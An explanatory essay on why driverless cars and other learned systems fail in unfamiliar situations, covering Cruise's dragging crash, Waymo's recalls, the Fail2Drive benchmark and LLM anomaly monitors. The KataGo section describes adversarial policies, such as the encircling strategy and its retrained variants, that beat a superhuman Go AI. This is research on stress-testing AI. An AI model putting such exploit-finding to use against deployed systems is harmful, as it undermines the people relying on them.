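The software's next error was more serious. Its response depended partly on which side of the car it identified as struck. Just before impact, the woman was lying so low that the lidar sensors used to determine this could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and registered a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but the programmed response to a side impact was to pull over to the outermost lane.

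The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second and then moved off again with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph. It was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. The car finally stopped because of a mismatch in the speed of its wheels, which the software handled as a mechanical fault.

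Cruise's software got the woman's location wrong. A better label for her would not have changed the outcome, because after a collision the software already treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person.

Exponent wrote that an attentive driver would have realised there had been an impact and wouldn't have driven on without finding out more. A driver would have connected three facts: a woman had just fallen in front of the car, there was a bump, and she was no longer visible ahead. The car had recorded data corresponding to each of these. One of its side cameras showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, and the software briefly detected the legs but didn't track them. Of the four crashes, this comes closest to what Brachman and Levesque mean by a lack of common sense, because the system had most of the relevant information and did not combine it. The error began with poor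 perception, and the car dragged her because its fallback was unsuitable.

A simple rule could have prevented the dragging. After contact with anything that might be a person, the car would stay where it was until a human had checked. Cruise had remote staff in Arizona who received reports of collisions, but the car began moving again 1.83 seconds after the impact, far too soon for them to intervene. One of them reportedly saw that it was already pulling over. A car that waits for a check after every minor bump may block a lane, which pulling over was meant to avoid, but that seems acceptable when the car may have hit a pedestrian.

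On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. According to Cruise, one of the department's reasons was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging when they met the morning after the crash. The other investigation that Cruise filed, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before that day's meetings with officials. Cruise's staff tried to play a full video, but internet problems probably kept some officials from seeing all of it, and nobody mentioned the dragging. The firm found no proof of intent to mislead, though it had not interviewed the regulators. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned and that the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its employees.

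## Which situations still defeat robotaxis in 2025 and 2026?

Most recorded robotaxi failures from 2025 and 2026 happened where something had temporarily changed how the road worked. Workers had closed a freeway lane with cones, a police officer was overriding the traffic lights, a school bus had stopped with its red lights flashing, or a power cut had turned the signals off. A car that kept to its map and the usual rules would do the wrong thing in each case.

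The best evidence comes from recall filings. Manufacturers must report the safety defects they find to NHTSA, which publishes the reports. The explanations in these reports are the companies' own. For a robotaxi, a recall usually means new software or a new restriction on where the car may drive, rather than a workshop visit. The table lists Waymo's recalls since December 2025.

| Filed | Cars | What the cars did | Known events | Remedy |
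|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on past stopped school buses | 12 citations | Software update |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for a flooded road | 1 | Limits on where and when the cars drive |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 13 | Software update and operating changes |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 11 | No freeway driving, fix in development |
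| November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for an officer's hand signal | 1 collision | Software update |

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a planned construction zone. Five more cars did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes, including improvements to how the cars detected and responded to closures.

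On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into an area where people were working. "The Waymo started freaking out as we got closer to the merge," one passenger said, according to The Washington Times (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on 8 June to issue a recall.

The filing gives two possible causes, and both may have applied. The software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, which would be a perception failure. It may also have given too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway, and so treated the closed lane as the better option. In the second case, the car could have detected the cones correctly and driven between them anyway.

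Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. The update helped the cars recognize construction zones, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of closures that road authorities had planned, and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a construction zone. The additional options for remote staff suggest that Waymo expected a few cars to still enter these zones.

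*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites the new recall documents in reporting eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated the software again to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three cars drove into freeway lanes that workers had closed with cones. Nobody was hurt in any of the eleven incidents, and none of the cars hit anything.

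California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from testing or carrying passengers on the state's freeways, effective 11 November. A spokesman said driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones with workers and equipment, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026). The ban will last until Waymo shows the department that it has dealt with the problem. A week later, Waymo stopped driving on freeways nationwide, and on 19 November it filed the two recalls at the bottom of the table. At the end of November it still had no permanent fix for the closed lanes.

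Press reports differ on the size of the November recalls. Rivers gives 4,488 cars for each, and Wilkins gives more than 4,400. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report of 3,871. That figure almost certainly comes from the June recall, because NHTSA (2026) used it in the letter acknowledging that recall. The June recall covered only fifth-generation cars that could drive on freeways without a driver, while the November recalls also covered the sixth generation, so a larger number for November makes sense.

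### Why the June fix did not carry over

Two rounds of changes, or three counting those Waymo made in April, had failed before the last three cars entered a closed lane. Waymo has not published a technical explanation, but the filings and some general facts about planning software suggest a few possible explanations.

Planning software commonly adds up penalties for the problems with each possible path, then chooses the path with the lowest total. Suppose, using invented numbers, that staying in its lane would bring a car too close to a lorry, at a penalty of 10. The penalty for driving in a closed lane is 50, multiplied by the estimated probability that the lane is closed. If the next lane is closed but its cones are arranged oddly, the software might estimate that probability at only 15%. The penalty for moving over is then 7.5, so the car enters the closed lane.

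Engineers could respond by doubling the penalty to 100. The expected penalty for moving over is now 15, so the car stays where it is, and a replay of the original incident shows that the fix works. But at a darker site with cones further apart, the software might put the probability at 5%. The expected penalty would then be 5, and the car would make the same mistake again.

A penalty of 1,000 would prevent that too, but it would also keep the car out of an open lane whenever the software estimated more than a 1% chance of a closure. Braking on a freeway for a stray cone is also dangerous. Changing the car's priorities therefore has limited benefit without better recognition, which has to work at sites the engineers have not seen.

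Closures are hard to recognise because they have no standard appearance on camera. In Phoenix the cue was a sign at a ramp, and in the Bay Area it was a row of cones beside the next lane. A human driver can treat these as the same because both mean that people are working ahead and don't want traffic there. A network that learned to recognise closures from examples may have learned only what those examples looked like, which is the kind of shortcut Geirhos and colleagues described.

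We can also learn less from the thirteen events in the June filing than from thirteen independent failures, because they happened on only three days. Every car ran much the same software, so when one misjudged a site, others that reached it were likely to misjudge it too. The thirteen recordings may show only three or so layouts of signs and cones.

The June software may have helped without being good enough. The number of events was similar over 38 days in spring and 40 days in autumn, but Waymo had a larger fleet in autumn and restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. Without the number of freeway miles in each period, we can't tell whether the rate fell. The regulator was concerned about workers on foot, and a lower rate was not enough to satisfy it.

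TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* (2026) argues that none of this should be treated as a rare case, because construction zones are a daily feature of American freeways. That seems right about construction zones in general, but many of the particular layouts may well be rare. An engineer who groups all these layouts under "construction zone" could easily conclude that the training data covers them.

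### Police officers in the road

One other incident contributed to California's order. The day after the three cars entered the closed lanes, a Waymo car came up behind a traffic break, in which one or more Highway Patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. Officers do this to clear debris or slow traffic before a crash site. The Waymo car tried to get past and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

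In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes meeting his first traffic break soon after he moved to California. He had never heard of the practice and was confused, but he used common sense. An officer swerving about with the lights on probably wasn't inviting drivers to race, so he slowed down and stayed behind. Hogan had no rule for the situation and worked out what to do from what the officer was evidently trying to achieve, which is close to what Brachman and Levesque mean by common sense.

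The June software improved the car's response to emergency vehicles, but according to the filing, only when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. A traffic break can happen on open freeway with no cones in sight. If the filing is accurate, the improvement would not have applied here, although a human driver would find the two situations very similar.

Waymo's recall over manual traffic control followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car had followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

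A person would assume that an order to stop still holds when a bus passes in front of the officer who gave it. Software can do the same by storing the order, as most of the cars in the rooftop tests did with road signs. But a stored hand signal is less reliable than a stored sign, because a sign stays valid until the car has passed it, while an officer may change the signal at any moment, even when out of sight. It is safest for the car to wait until the officer is visible again. If the officer has left, the car needs another way to determine that it may go.

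Hogan adds that the person waving the car through a red light may not be a police officer, and that an officer's detour may lead onto a freeway, where the car is not allowed to drive. He expects the company to deal with such problems one recall at a time.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove on while the lights were still flashing. In the earliest known case, on 22 September 2025, a car slowed to 5 mph and continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm. The cars hit nobody, but police or school authorities issued 12 citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November.

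The cause was a conflict between two sensible rules. Waymo's software stops for school buses, but it is also designed to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. An August software release had changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Afterward, the software would sometimes treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on to clear the way.

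Both rules had been in the software before August without causing this problem, so an update caused the failure. Stopped school buses were also familiar to the system. The cars detected the bus and began to respond correctly, but the software then gave priority to the wrong rule. A driver would know that a bus with its stop arm out is not trying to go anywhere. I think the system had this knowledge but did not apply it, since the flashing lights were already part of its reason for stopping.

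Between 5 and 17 November 2025, Waymo installed a fix that prioritizes staying stopped. Austin's school district still wanted the company to keep away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could be sure the cars would obey the law, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

A year later, NHTSA announced an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. It covers nearly 3,000 cars, and Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix. The conflict between the two rules may be only one of several reasons the cars pass buses. According to the recall filing, Waymo's engineers found the conflict while studying "increased rates" of such events, which implies that some had happened before the August release. The inquiry has not yet reached a conclusion.

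NHTSA and the NTSB are also investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. Any driver should expect children near a school, so the crash may not count as an unusual situation.

### Comparable failures at other companies

Waymo appears most often in this record partly because it runs by far the largest driverless fleet in the United States, but other companies have had similar trouble. In April 2025, a robotaxi from Zoox, which Amazon owns, collided with a car in Las Vegas. The car had approached the road slowly from the side and then stopped, but Zoox's software had predicted that it would keep coming. Zoox recalled 270 vehicles the next month. In December it recalled 332 vehicles because they could cross the centre line near intersections and stop in the path of oncoming traffic.

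The closest parallel to the closed freeway lanes is an August 2025 accident in Chongqing, China, where a robotaxi from Baidu's Apollo Go service fell into a construction pit while carrying a passenger, who was unhurt. The pit reportedly had barriers and warning signs around it. There is no recall filing to explain how the car got past them, so poor perception is as likely a cause as any other.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using Full Self-Driving had run red lights and driven on the wrong side of the road. These reports are weak evidence about unusual situations, because a working red light is among the most familiar things on the road. The cars also had human drivers who were supposed to supervise.

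### Keeping the car away from trouble

Companies can handle situations that their software can't by either keeping the car out of such places or letting it request help from a person. A car's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds and weather in which it may drive itself. Companies can shrink this domain quickly because they don't have to change how the car perceives or plans.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. The software detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down and then drove into it. Waymo recalled all 3,791 of its driverless cars after this one incident because they all shared the defect.

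The car detected that the road ahead might be impassable but did not stop. A human driver who could not judge the depth would turn round. Stopping in a live lane on a fast road is also risky, and the software may have given that risk too much weight, though the filing does not give a reason.

On the day of the event, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. It called this an interim remedy while it worked on a permanent one. The restriction protects passengers from a forecast storm without making the software any better at handling water, so it would not help if a water main burst on a dry day.

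The freeway ban is a blunter version of the same remedy. It should keep robotaxis out of closed freeway lanes entirely, but passengers get slower trips, as eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* pointed out in June about an earlier restriction. City streets also have closed lanes and police officers, and banning robotaxis from those streets would hardly be practical.

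### Asking a person, and the San Francisco power cut

In remote assistance, human staff advise a driverless car from a distance when it requests help. At Waymo, the staff don't normally steer, but supply common sense for the few seconds in which the car needs it. The car sends a question with its camera views, a staff member answers it or suggests a path, and the car's software carries out the manoeuvre.

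Remote help works only if the software detects that something is wrong, and the software in the cars that drove into closed freeway lanes may not have. The help also has to arrive in time. At 65 mph, a car would travel about 950 feet while waiting ten seconds for an answer. Cruise's staff had less than two seconds before their car moved off with a woman underneath it.

When a robotaxi requests remote help, a person has to be free to answer. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left about 130,000 homes and businesses without electricity and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo cars stopped at intersections and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service that evening.

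Waymo explained a few days later that its software already treated a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections on the day of the outage. But the cars sometimes sent staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go. With so many lights out at once, these requests piled up, and some cars waited a long time for an answer.

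A hypothetical example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that 1,000 cars share 50 staff and each request takes half a minute to answer, so the staff can handle 100 requests a minute. On a normal evening, each car requests help once every half hour. This adds up to about 33 requests a minute, so hardly anyone waits.

During a power cut, each car might ask for help after every four minutes of driving. If nobody had to wait, the 1,000 cars would make 250 requests a minute, but the staff can still answer only 100. Each car therefore gets an answer once every ten minutes on average, spending four minutes driving and six standing at a dark traffic light. At any moment, about 600 cars are blocking intersections.

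Hiring more staff for a normal evening would barely help, because a power cut makes many cars send confirmation requests at once. Human drivers don't have this problem, since each decides for themselves how to cross when the traffic lights are out. Waymo said it had introduced the requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Its remedy was to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively, with the software making more of the decisions without staff.

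## Can more training data remove the surprises?

An obvious response to failures like Waymo's is to collect more data, including a recording of every failure, until hardly anything on the road is new to the system. Whether this can work depends on how many kinds of unusual events there are and how much the system learns from each one.

### Estimating what is still missing

A company can't list the kinds of event that its cars have never met, but it can estimate how often they will meet one. The method goes back to I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) recounts, developed it while working on German ciphers during the Second World War:

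chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ events seen so far

Suppose a fleet has logged 10,000 unusual events, and 600 kinds of event appear in the log exactly once. The chance that the next unusual event will be of a new kind is then about 600/10,000, or 6%.

To see why this works, suppose that an event picked at random from the log came last. It was new only if the log contains no other event of its kind, which is true of 600 of the 10,000 events. The next event should be about as likely to be new as the last one was.

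More driving lowers the 6% chance, but perhaps very slowly. Under one heavy-tailed pattern, in which a large share of events belongs to very rare kinds, the chance falls with the fifth root of the number of events. Ten times as many events would lower it only to about 3.8%, and halving it would take 32 times as many. According to *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015), the estimate's percentage error shrinks with more data when the tail is heavy, but not always when rare kinds run out quickly.

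The answer also depends on what counts as a kind. The thirteen closed-lane events in Waymo's June recall came in groups of one, five and seven. If "closed freeway lane" is a single kind, no kind occurred exactly once and the estimate is zero. If each day's layout of signs and cones is a separate kind, one of the thirteen events is the only one of its kind and the estimate is about 8%. Thirteen related events are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the failures in autumn suggest that counting each layout separately was closer to how the software worked.

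A new kind of event needn't be dangerous, of course. Most are presumably like the squirrel with the thimble.

### Fixing one surprise at a time

Philip Koopman (2018), a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on self-driving car safety, compared two imaginary worlds in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a NASA workshop talk. In both, a car meets one unsafe surprise every million miles. The first world has 100 kinds of surprise, each met once every 100 million miles, while the second has 100,000 kinds, each met once every 100 billion miles.

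Suppose a fleet of self-driving cars meets one surprise every million miles. After a billion test miles, it would have met about 1,000 surprises. If there were 100 equally common kinds of surprise, the fleet would have met each kind about ten times, and with luck its engineers would have fixed them all. If there were 100,000 kinds, it would have met only about 1% of them. Even if every fix worked, the cars would then go 1.01 million miles between surprises instead of 1 million.

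A company could apply the Good-Turing estimate to its own logs to distinguish between these worlds. With 100 kinds of surprise, almost certainly none would have occurred exactly once, so the estimate would be close to zero. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be the only one of their kind, so the estimate would be about 99%. Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slide. Real roads probably lie between his two worlds, with some common hazards and a great many rare ones.

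*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), his summary of the argument, concludes that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing may never make cars safe enough, and that a car also needs a way to detect when it has met a surprise. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) adds that, with a heavy tail, a company might not be able to afford to find enough of the unknown hazards, even if all its evidence about the known ones looked good.

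In his arithmetic, Koopman assumes that each fix removes exactly one kind of surprise, and I think this assumption matters as much as the number of kinds. If the 100,000 kinds fell into 1,000 families of 100, and a system that had met one member of a family could handle the rest, a fleet would meet about 63% of the families in a billion miles. Its cars would then go 2.7 million miles between surprises, and 20 million after the fleet had driven three billion miles. If fixes don't carry over even to the next site, as happened with Waymo's June update, the cars would go fewer than Koopman's 1.01 million miles between surprises.

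Families are hard to define in advance because many surprises are new combinations of familiar things. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman describes a pedestrian with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If the pole is loose, the person is probably a road worker, and the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". Any decent training set contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but it may not contain both of these scenes. Fifty such elements give 19,600 possible combinations of three.

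Koopman now doubts that companies will solve this by training in the foreseeable future. He adds that retraining on a known problem may not work, citing a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help Waymo teach its cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that end-to-end learning makes bad habits harder to remove, but he calls this speculation.

### The same route with one thing changed

Researchers can use a simulator to measure how well a driving model applies what it has learned to new situations. For *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) built 200 short routes in CARLA, the simulator that most academic driving research uses. The test is closed-loop, meaning that the model's actions change what it encounters next.

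The routes come in 100 pairs. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains something that standard CARLA doesn't, such as an animal crossing where a pedestrian normally would. There are 17 new kinds of scenario. Earlier CARLA tests mostly reused scenarios from training, so a model could score well by memorising them.

The researchers ran seven driving models and a program of hand-written rules that they call an expert. The table shows the percentage of routes each completed successfully.

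| Model | What it receives | Familiar routes | Unfamiliar routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% |
| Orion (uses a language model) | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| SimLingo (uses a language model) | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact positions of objects | 85.0% | 58.0% |
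| Rule-based expert | Full knowledge of the scene | 97.0% | 95.3% |

The seven models' success rates fell by an average of 22.8% in relative terms. The average success rate fell by 15 percentage points, from 63% to 48%.

PlanT 2.0's performance fell the most, even though the simulator gave it the exact position of every object, so perception errors can't explain its failures. For example, it often failed to stop when a row of trucks or hay bales blocked the whole road.

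Gerstenecker and colleagues also broke down the results for the four strongest models (HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT) by type of change. They used a score that combines success rate with a measure of driving quality.

| What the change required | Average fall in score |
|---|---|
| New behaviour, such as waiting at a blocked road | 53.6% |
| Steering round an unfamiliar obstacle | 33.6% |
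| Slowing or stopping for something that looked unfamiliar | 7.2% |
| Ignoring something harmless | 4.4% |

The 53.6% fall overstates the effect of unfamiliarity. Each blocked road was compared with the same road when empty, which is easy for any of these models, so the fall reflects the difficulty of the new task as well as its novelty. Comparisons where the researchers swapped one obstacle for another better isolate the effect of unfamiliarity.

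Some of those swaps exposed the kind of shortcut that Geirhos and colleagues found in image classifiers. CARLA's construction sites always have the same warning sign and cones. When the researchers removed the main sign, TransFuser++'s score fell from 33 to 0. PlanT still scored 100 with cones but 0 without them, even though the obstruction was still there and PlanT had its position. PlanT also swerved to avoid a single mailbox on the centre line, apparently because it stood where a cone often would. These models had learned to change lanes for certain objects in certain places rather than for any object blocking the lane.

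HiP-AD and TransFuser++ were more likely to respond properly to deer and zebras than to pigs and crocodiles. HiP-AD sometimes drew its "pedestrian" box around an animal's legs.

The worst scenario was a wall across the road, usually printed with a photograph of a road. All four models' scores fell from around 100 to 0. SimLingo planned a path into the picture and detected a car in it. TransFuser++ also failed, although it had lidar, which detects a solid surface regardless of what is printed on it.

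Gerstenecker and colleagues also found that when a situation was new or unclear, the models usually carried on along the lane instead of stopping or waiting. In one scenario, a few people walk along the road ahead of the car, which only has to follow slowly or overtake safely. SimLingo collided with them in 87% of cases. It sometimes described a car or cyclist that wasn't there and chose its speed accordingly. In *BLUE*, Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that having SimLingo generate language improved its driving on 14.5% of routes in another CARLA test and worsened it on 23.6%.

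Altered stop signs, by contrast, caused little trouble. Snow, stickers and other coverings had no effect on three of the four models. The fourth, SimLingo, made stopping errors in 33% of cases, up from 6%, but it still recognised the signs and stopped too far from the line.

The rule-based expert lost less than two percentage points, but the researchers had extended its rules to cover the new scenarios. Its score therefore shows that the routes were solvable. It doesn't show that hand-written rules cope with surprises or outperform learning. Extending the rules was an example of Koopman's cycle of failing and fixing, carried out by researchers who already knew the test scenarios.

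The seven models' scores also don't show that training on large amounts of data fails. The models trained in standard CARLA, which has few kinds of obstacle, so they saw much less variety than a robotaxi company's recordings contain. More varied training data might well have taught them that hay bales are solid.

### Unlimited practice at Go

The Go program KataGo had no shortage of training data, since it could generate as many practice games as its developers' computing power allowed. Go is a board game in which two players place stones and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, and its training used the equivalent of one graphics processor running for more than 15,000 days. It searches ahead before each move, and researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions it considers. With 4,096 visits a move, it was already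 much stronger than the best human players.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. Its first trick was to get KataGo to end the game too early, which worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then gave KataGo a rule against ending games too early, and that trick failed in all 1,000 games they tried.

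After training against the repaired version of KataGo, the attacker exploited a much worse weakness. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often reversed that estimate only one move before it lost the ring.

This encircling strategy beat KataGo in every game when KataGo didn't search and in 97% of games at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, which could take more than an hour a move on a good home computer, the strategy still won 72% of 50 games. Yet amateurs could easily beat the attacking program.

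One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

### Three attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08% of its practice games started from positions in which the encircling strategy was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But after Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained the attacker further against the updated KataGo, the attacker won 47% of games with a slightly different version of the same strategy, even when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move.

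In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this repair and two other repairs. In one, they spent nine rounds alternating between training the attacker and training KataGo. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which combines local patches of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table gives the win rates of attackers trained or retrained against each version. The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, the team's plain-language summary.

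| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023, trained on encircling positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same version | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024, trained on more such positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these attackers used some form of encirclement. To a person, the versions differ only in details such as the ring's size and contents, and all are about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had to learn them more or less one by one.

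The repairs had some effect. Training against any one fixed attack worked well and took little computing, and new attacks took more computing to find than before. After the nine rounds, one freshly trained attacker won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a full defence, though in their experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them.

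Researchers suspect that self-play caused the Go program KataGo's weakness. KataGo usually played against a copy of itself, which had no reason to try a strategy that looked so bad, so millions more games of the same sort might never have included it. The Good-Turing estimate would have missed the danger too, because it is reliable only when the next event comes from the same source as the earlier ones, and an opponent looking for gaps is a different source.

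This is better evidence about stickers on signs than about closed lanes, because someone who designs a sticker can search for whatever the training left out. Road workers aren't looking for those gaps, and ordinary traffic will seldom expose a system's worst weakness.

KataGo has changed since these tests. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, lost the first game of a series against it in Seoul but won the next two (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). His win in the second game was the first by a professional against KataGo in an official game, though he had a two-stone head start, according to 천 (2026) in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*. Shin's wins don't seem to have relied on encirclement, so they don't show whether that weakness remains.

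KataGo's developers have also released a new transformer-based network, which the Go analysis service AI Sensei says misreads complicated fights less often. It may resist encirclement better, but the transformer that Tseng and colleagues built did not. The newest official network they tested dates from May 2024, so it is unclear whether the encirclement strategy still beats today's KataGo.

### What data and simulation can do

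More practice is still useful. KataGo became stronger than any human by playing a very large number of simulated games, and its weakness affects very few of the games that people play.

Driving models have also improved quickly in simulation. Ling and colleagues collected success rates on Bench2Drive, a CARLA test of 220 routes, ranging from 16% for UniAD, a 2023 design, to 76% for their own 2026 system. Both better designs and better training data contributed to this improvement, so it doesn't show how much data alone can do. The test also uses mostly the kinds of scenarios that the models had trained on.

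But the improvement did carry over to unfamiliar routes. In Fail2Drive, the models that did best on familiar routes declined the most on unfamiliar ones, yet they still did much better there than the other models. TransFuser++ completed 61% of the unfamiliar routes, while UniAD completed only 36% of the familiar ones. These completion rates would matter more to a passenger than the size of the decline.

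Simulation can also supply events that a fleet would hardly ever meet. If a kind of surprise occurs once every 100 billion miles, no company will record many examples, but a simulator can stage it thousands of times in an afternoon. Self-play is another way to generate practice, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) argue for it in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. Gerstenecker and colleagues list that paper among recent ones with increasingly strong claims about robustness. Its model was not among the seven in Fail2Drive, so those results don't count against it. The KataGo example still raises the question of how such a model copes with road users who behave quite unlike itself.

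Koopman objects that simulation tests only what someone has thought of. This is a real limit, but engineers don't have to think of every case individually. An engineer who thinks of "objects blocking the lane" can have software generate thousands of shapes, sizes and positions, most of which nobody has pictured. The cars can then practise on a whole family of situations before they meet any member of it on the road. Simulation doesn't help with a family that no one has thought of, such as a traffic break for engineers who have never driven in California.

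Koopman accepts that a company doesn't have to catch every surprise, only enough of them that people will accept the remaining risk. He thinks this is at least a decade away, if it can be done at all. He may be too pessimistic if models learn to generalise more broadly from each case. In the meantime, he argues, remote staff have to deal with whatever the training missed.

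## Do driving models that reason in words handle unfamiliar situations better?

Recordings of rare events accumulate slowly, but people have written a great deal about floods, parades and children who chase balls. A model trained on text and images from the web has learned much of this everyday knowledge. Some developers therefore have such a model describe the scene and reason in words about what to do before steering.

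*A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun et al., 2026) gives a typical example. When a ball rolls into the street, a sensible driver slows down because a child may run after it. A planner that only avoids the objects on its list has no reason to slow down, since the child isn't on the list yet. A language model can easily infer from the ball that a child may follow.

A vision-language-action model is a vision-language model extended to output a driving path as well as text. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one from the chip maker NVIDIA. An encoder converts the camera images into numbers, and a language model combines these with the car's recent movements to generate a short explanation of what to do and why. A decoder then outputs the path for the next 6.4 seconds, with a point every tenth of a second. The decoder has access to the images as well as the explanation, so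 it could plan a path while making little use of the latter.

### A stop sign on a billboard, traffic lights on a truck

*Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) begins with two mistakes by real Teslas. One car was behind a truck loaded with unlit traffic lights, and its display showed a stream of lights passing through the car. In the other case, pictures of stop signs on roadside billboards caused sudden braking. The detectors were arguably right both times, because the truck was carrying traffic lights and the billboards did show stop signs. But neither kind of object was controlling traffic, and the cars made no use of that fact.

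The team rebuilt both scenes in the CARLA simulator, using a simple planner that obeyed every stop sign and traffic light it detected. The car always stopped somewhere unsafe, such as the middle of an intersection or a freeway. The team then added a monitor that ran twice a second. An object detector turned the camera image into a list of phrases, and a language model answered four questions about each item, including whether drivers commonly see it and whether it could lead the car into an unsafe manoeuvre. The prompt included a worked example about a pedestrian with a bright green balloon, which a car might mistake for a green light.

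The monitor flagged 94% of the billboards and 84% of the trucks. It also raised false alarms in 46% of its checks near ordinary traffic lights, too many for use in a real car. Most of the errors came from the object detector. When the researchers gave the monitor accurate descriptions of the scene instead, it flagged every billboard and truck, and false alarms near ordinary lights fell to 15%.

The criterion for success was lenient, because one alarm at any point while the object was in view was enough. If a truck stayed in view for ten checks, a monitor that raised alarms at random, with a 20% chance at each check (the false alarm rate in the truck scenes), would flag it at least once 89% of the time. But chance probably explains little of the result, because a standard detector of unfamiliar inputs flagged only 13% of the billboards, even though it had nearly as many false alarms in those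 scenes as the language model (11% of checks, against 14%).

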